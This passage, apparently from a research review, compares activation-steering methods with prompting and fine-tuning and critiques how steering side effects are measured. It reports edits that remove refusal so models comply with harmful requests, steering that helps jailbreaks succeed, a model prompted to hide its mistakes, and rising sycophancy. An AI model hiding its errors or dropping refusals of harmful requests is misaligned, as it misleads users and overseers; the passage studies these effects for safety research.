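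On GPT-2 Small, scaling and steering vectors offered similar trade-offs between effectiveness and faithfulness. Scaling supplied about 85 per cent of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and minimality, as expected from how minimality is counted. The edits that were most effective on the training prompts tended to be less faithful on new prompts, so scores on the training prompts would have been misleading.

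### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answer. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For each concept, they chose the steering strength using five instructions and tested it on five others.

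| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuned edit to activations (LoReFT) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning with few parameters (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Probe direction | 0.098 |

With every steering method, the instruction-following score fell steadily as the strength increased. The table doesn't show how much damage each method does at equal effect, because a low score can come from either a damaged answer or a missing concept. Wu and colleagues also plot the instruction-following score against the concept score as the strength varies, which is much closer to a matched comparison. At any given instruction-following score, ReFT-r1 expressed the concept most strongly among the steering methods.

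The ranking also depends on how carefully researchers choose the direction. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score by using labelled examples to select and name the features.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence of 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. The average covers all trials, so it may include settings that nobody would deploy. In the reward-hacking study, a written policy in the prompt did nearly as well as the best steering. Ostermann and colleagues note that comparisons with fine-tuning are still scarce.

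### Changes in other safety behaviours

*SteeringSafety* measures how an edit that targets one part of a model's safety affects the rest. It uses five steering methods to try to remove refusal, reduce made-up answers or reduce bias in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It then tests these behaviours and others, including flattery, morality, political views and reasoning, on 18 datasets.

Reasoning performance changed by less than 2 per cent on average, whatever the edit targeted. Social behaviours such as sycophancy worsened by up to 76 per cent. Removing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26 per cent, though the effect on Qwen was negligible. Edits meant to reduce made-up answers shifted political views by up to 25 per cent to the right or 28 per cent to the left, depending on the model. One of these edits also left Llama partly compliant with harmful requests,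 even when the edit was applied only to selected prompts.

Someone who checked only for changes in reasoning would have approved most of these edits. The refusal results are less relevant to a developer who wants a safer model, because the edit tested makes the model comply with harmful requests. The benchmark leaves out the opposite edit, which tends to make a model refuse everything.

The summary score for side effects is the root mean square of the changes on the other datasets. It gives large changes extra weight but can still hide them. If an edit changes one of 16 scores by 40 points and does not change the others, the result is 10, the same as for an edit that changes all 16 by 10 points.

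*SteeringSafety* also divides an edit's effect by its side effects, and this ratio can favour edits that do very little. An edit that closes 7 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, with side effects of 1 per cent, has a ratio of 7, while one that closes 60 per cent, with side effects of 10 per cent, has a ratio of only 6. One method in the benchmark has ratios above 7 for bias on two of the models, although no successful bias edit closed as much as 20 per cent of the gap.

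By default, the benchmark rejects any combination of layer and strength whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeds 0.1. Dropping this rule often more than doubled the side effects. But it also allowed stronger edits, so the result doesn't show that KL divergence is the right measure for comparing edits of equal effect. For refusal, steering only on selected prompts matched the effect of the unfiltered edits, with side effects close to those of the filtered ones.

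### Can we predict side effects from directions?

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, cover more behaviours than any of these benchmarks. They steer two Gemma models and a Qwen model towards 47 to 52 behaviours each, at five strengths that keep the text fluent, and have another language model score the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. This produced about 128,000 answers per model.

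Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded 1 point. A single pattern, in which the model either explained more and took more initiative or became terser, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance. However, roughly half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged without this pattern.

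In a small control test, edits in random directions at 7.5 times the normal strength changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. An edit's length is therefore a poor guide to its side effects when comparing edits in different directions, although the random edits did not have to produce any particular effect.

Ong and colleagues then tested whether similar steering directions affect each other's behaviours. The ordinary cosine between directions explained 6 per cent of the variation in side effects on Gemma-3-4B, 1 per cent on Gemma-3-12B and 19 per cent on Qwen. Correcting the cosine for the covariance of natural activations raised the figure to 21 and 23 per cent on the Gemma models but lowered it slightly on Qwen. Which measure predicts side effects better therefore depends on the model, and neither explains much of the variation.

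No measure of similarity, such as cosine, can correctly predict every effect of steering towards one behaviour on another, because it has the same value in both directions while the effects can be opposite. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose its uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs like these. Developers sometimes check that a steering vector has a low cosine with the refusal direction, but a low cosine didn't indicate that the vector would leave refusal unchanged.

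Taking the later layers into account worked better. Ong and colleagues used unsteered text to fit a linear map that predicts activations a few layers later. They passed each steering direction through this map and compared the result with probes for the other behaviours. This method got the direction of change right for 68 to 78 per cent of the side effects it predicted to be strongest, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting the size of a side effect, which depended mainly on the behaviour affected.

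All of these scores come from a language model. A second model's scores largely matched, but in a blind check by one of the researchers, only 4 of 15 behaviours met their preset standard for agreement.

### Where evaluations go wrong

Increasing the strength of edits makes almost any measure of size appear to predict harm, as in Nguyen and colleagues' test of COAST. The correlation can be strong even when the more harmful of two equally strong edits has the smaller size. Suppose researchers test two directions at strengths from 1 to 5, and both have the same required effect at each strength *s*. The first edit has size *s* and lowers accuracy by 1.2*s* points, while the second has size 1.2*s* and lowers it by *s* points. Across the ten edits, size and accuracy loss have a correlation of 0.91, even though the more harmful edit is the smaller one at every strength.

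Multiple-choice tests miss other kinds of damage. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that these tests usually depend on a single token, while in real use an edit has to work across a whole answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that Panickssery and colleagues' vectors lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by only a couple of points at moderate strength, but visibly worsened longer text at high strength. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering that made jailbreaks succeed more often barely changed scores on two knowledge tests.

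Even a full answer may be too short to show an edit's side effects. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a system prompt to instruct Llama-3.3-70B to hide its mistakes, then steered it back towards honesty. They compared constant addition with two methods that edit a token only when its projection falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. In single answers, all three methods raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence of about 87 to 89. In conversations of 5 or 10 turns, constant addition made the model repeat itself much more, both within and across turns. It also did the most damage to general abilities. *SteeringSafety* does not measure coherence, so it would not have detected the repetition.

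The coherence scores are similar partly because Herbster and colleagues chose the settings that gave the strongest effect while keeping at least 90 per cent of the original coherence. All the methods were therefore bound to look fairly coherent, and a measure used to choose an edit can't also serve as an independent test of it.

The same applies when an edit is optimized using the measure that later scores it. Stoehr and colleagues train their edits to lower a KL divergence and then use the same divergence to score faithfulness. Testing on new prompts guards against overfitting, but it can't show whether a low divergence means little harm. Wang and colleagues' off-target measure has a similar weakness when used to evaluate FishBack, which chooses its edits using a closely related quantity. Wu and colleagues use one language model both to choose the steering strength and to give the final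 score, so any bias in that model's ratings affects both.

An independent check must use tests that played no part in choosing the edit. *How Far Can You Steer?* held out a set of maths problems and a test of predicting ordinary text. Some edits that stayed within budget on the three protected tests still worsened performance on these held-out tests.
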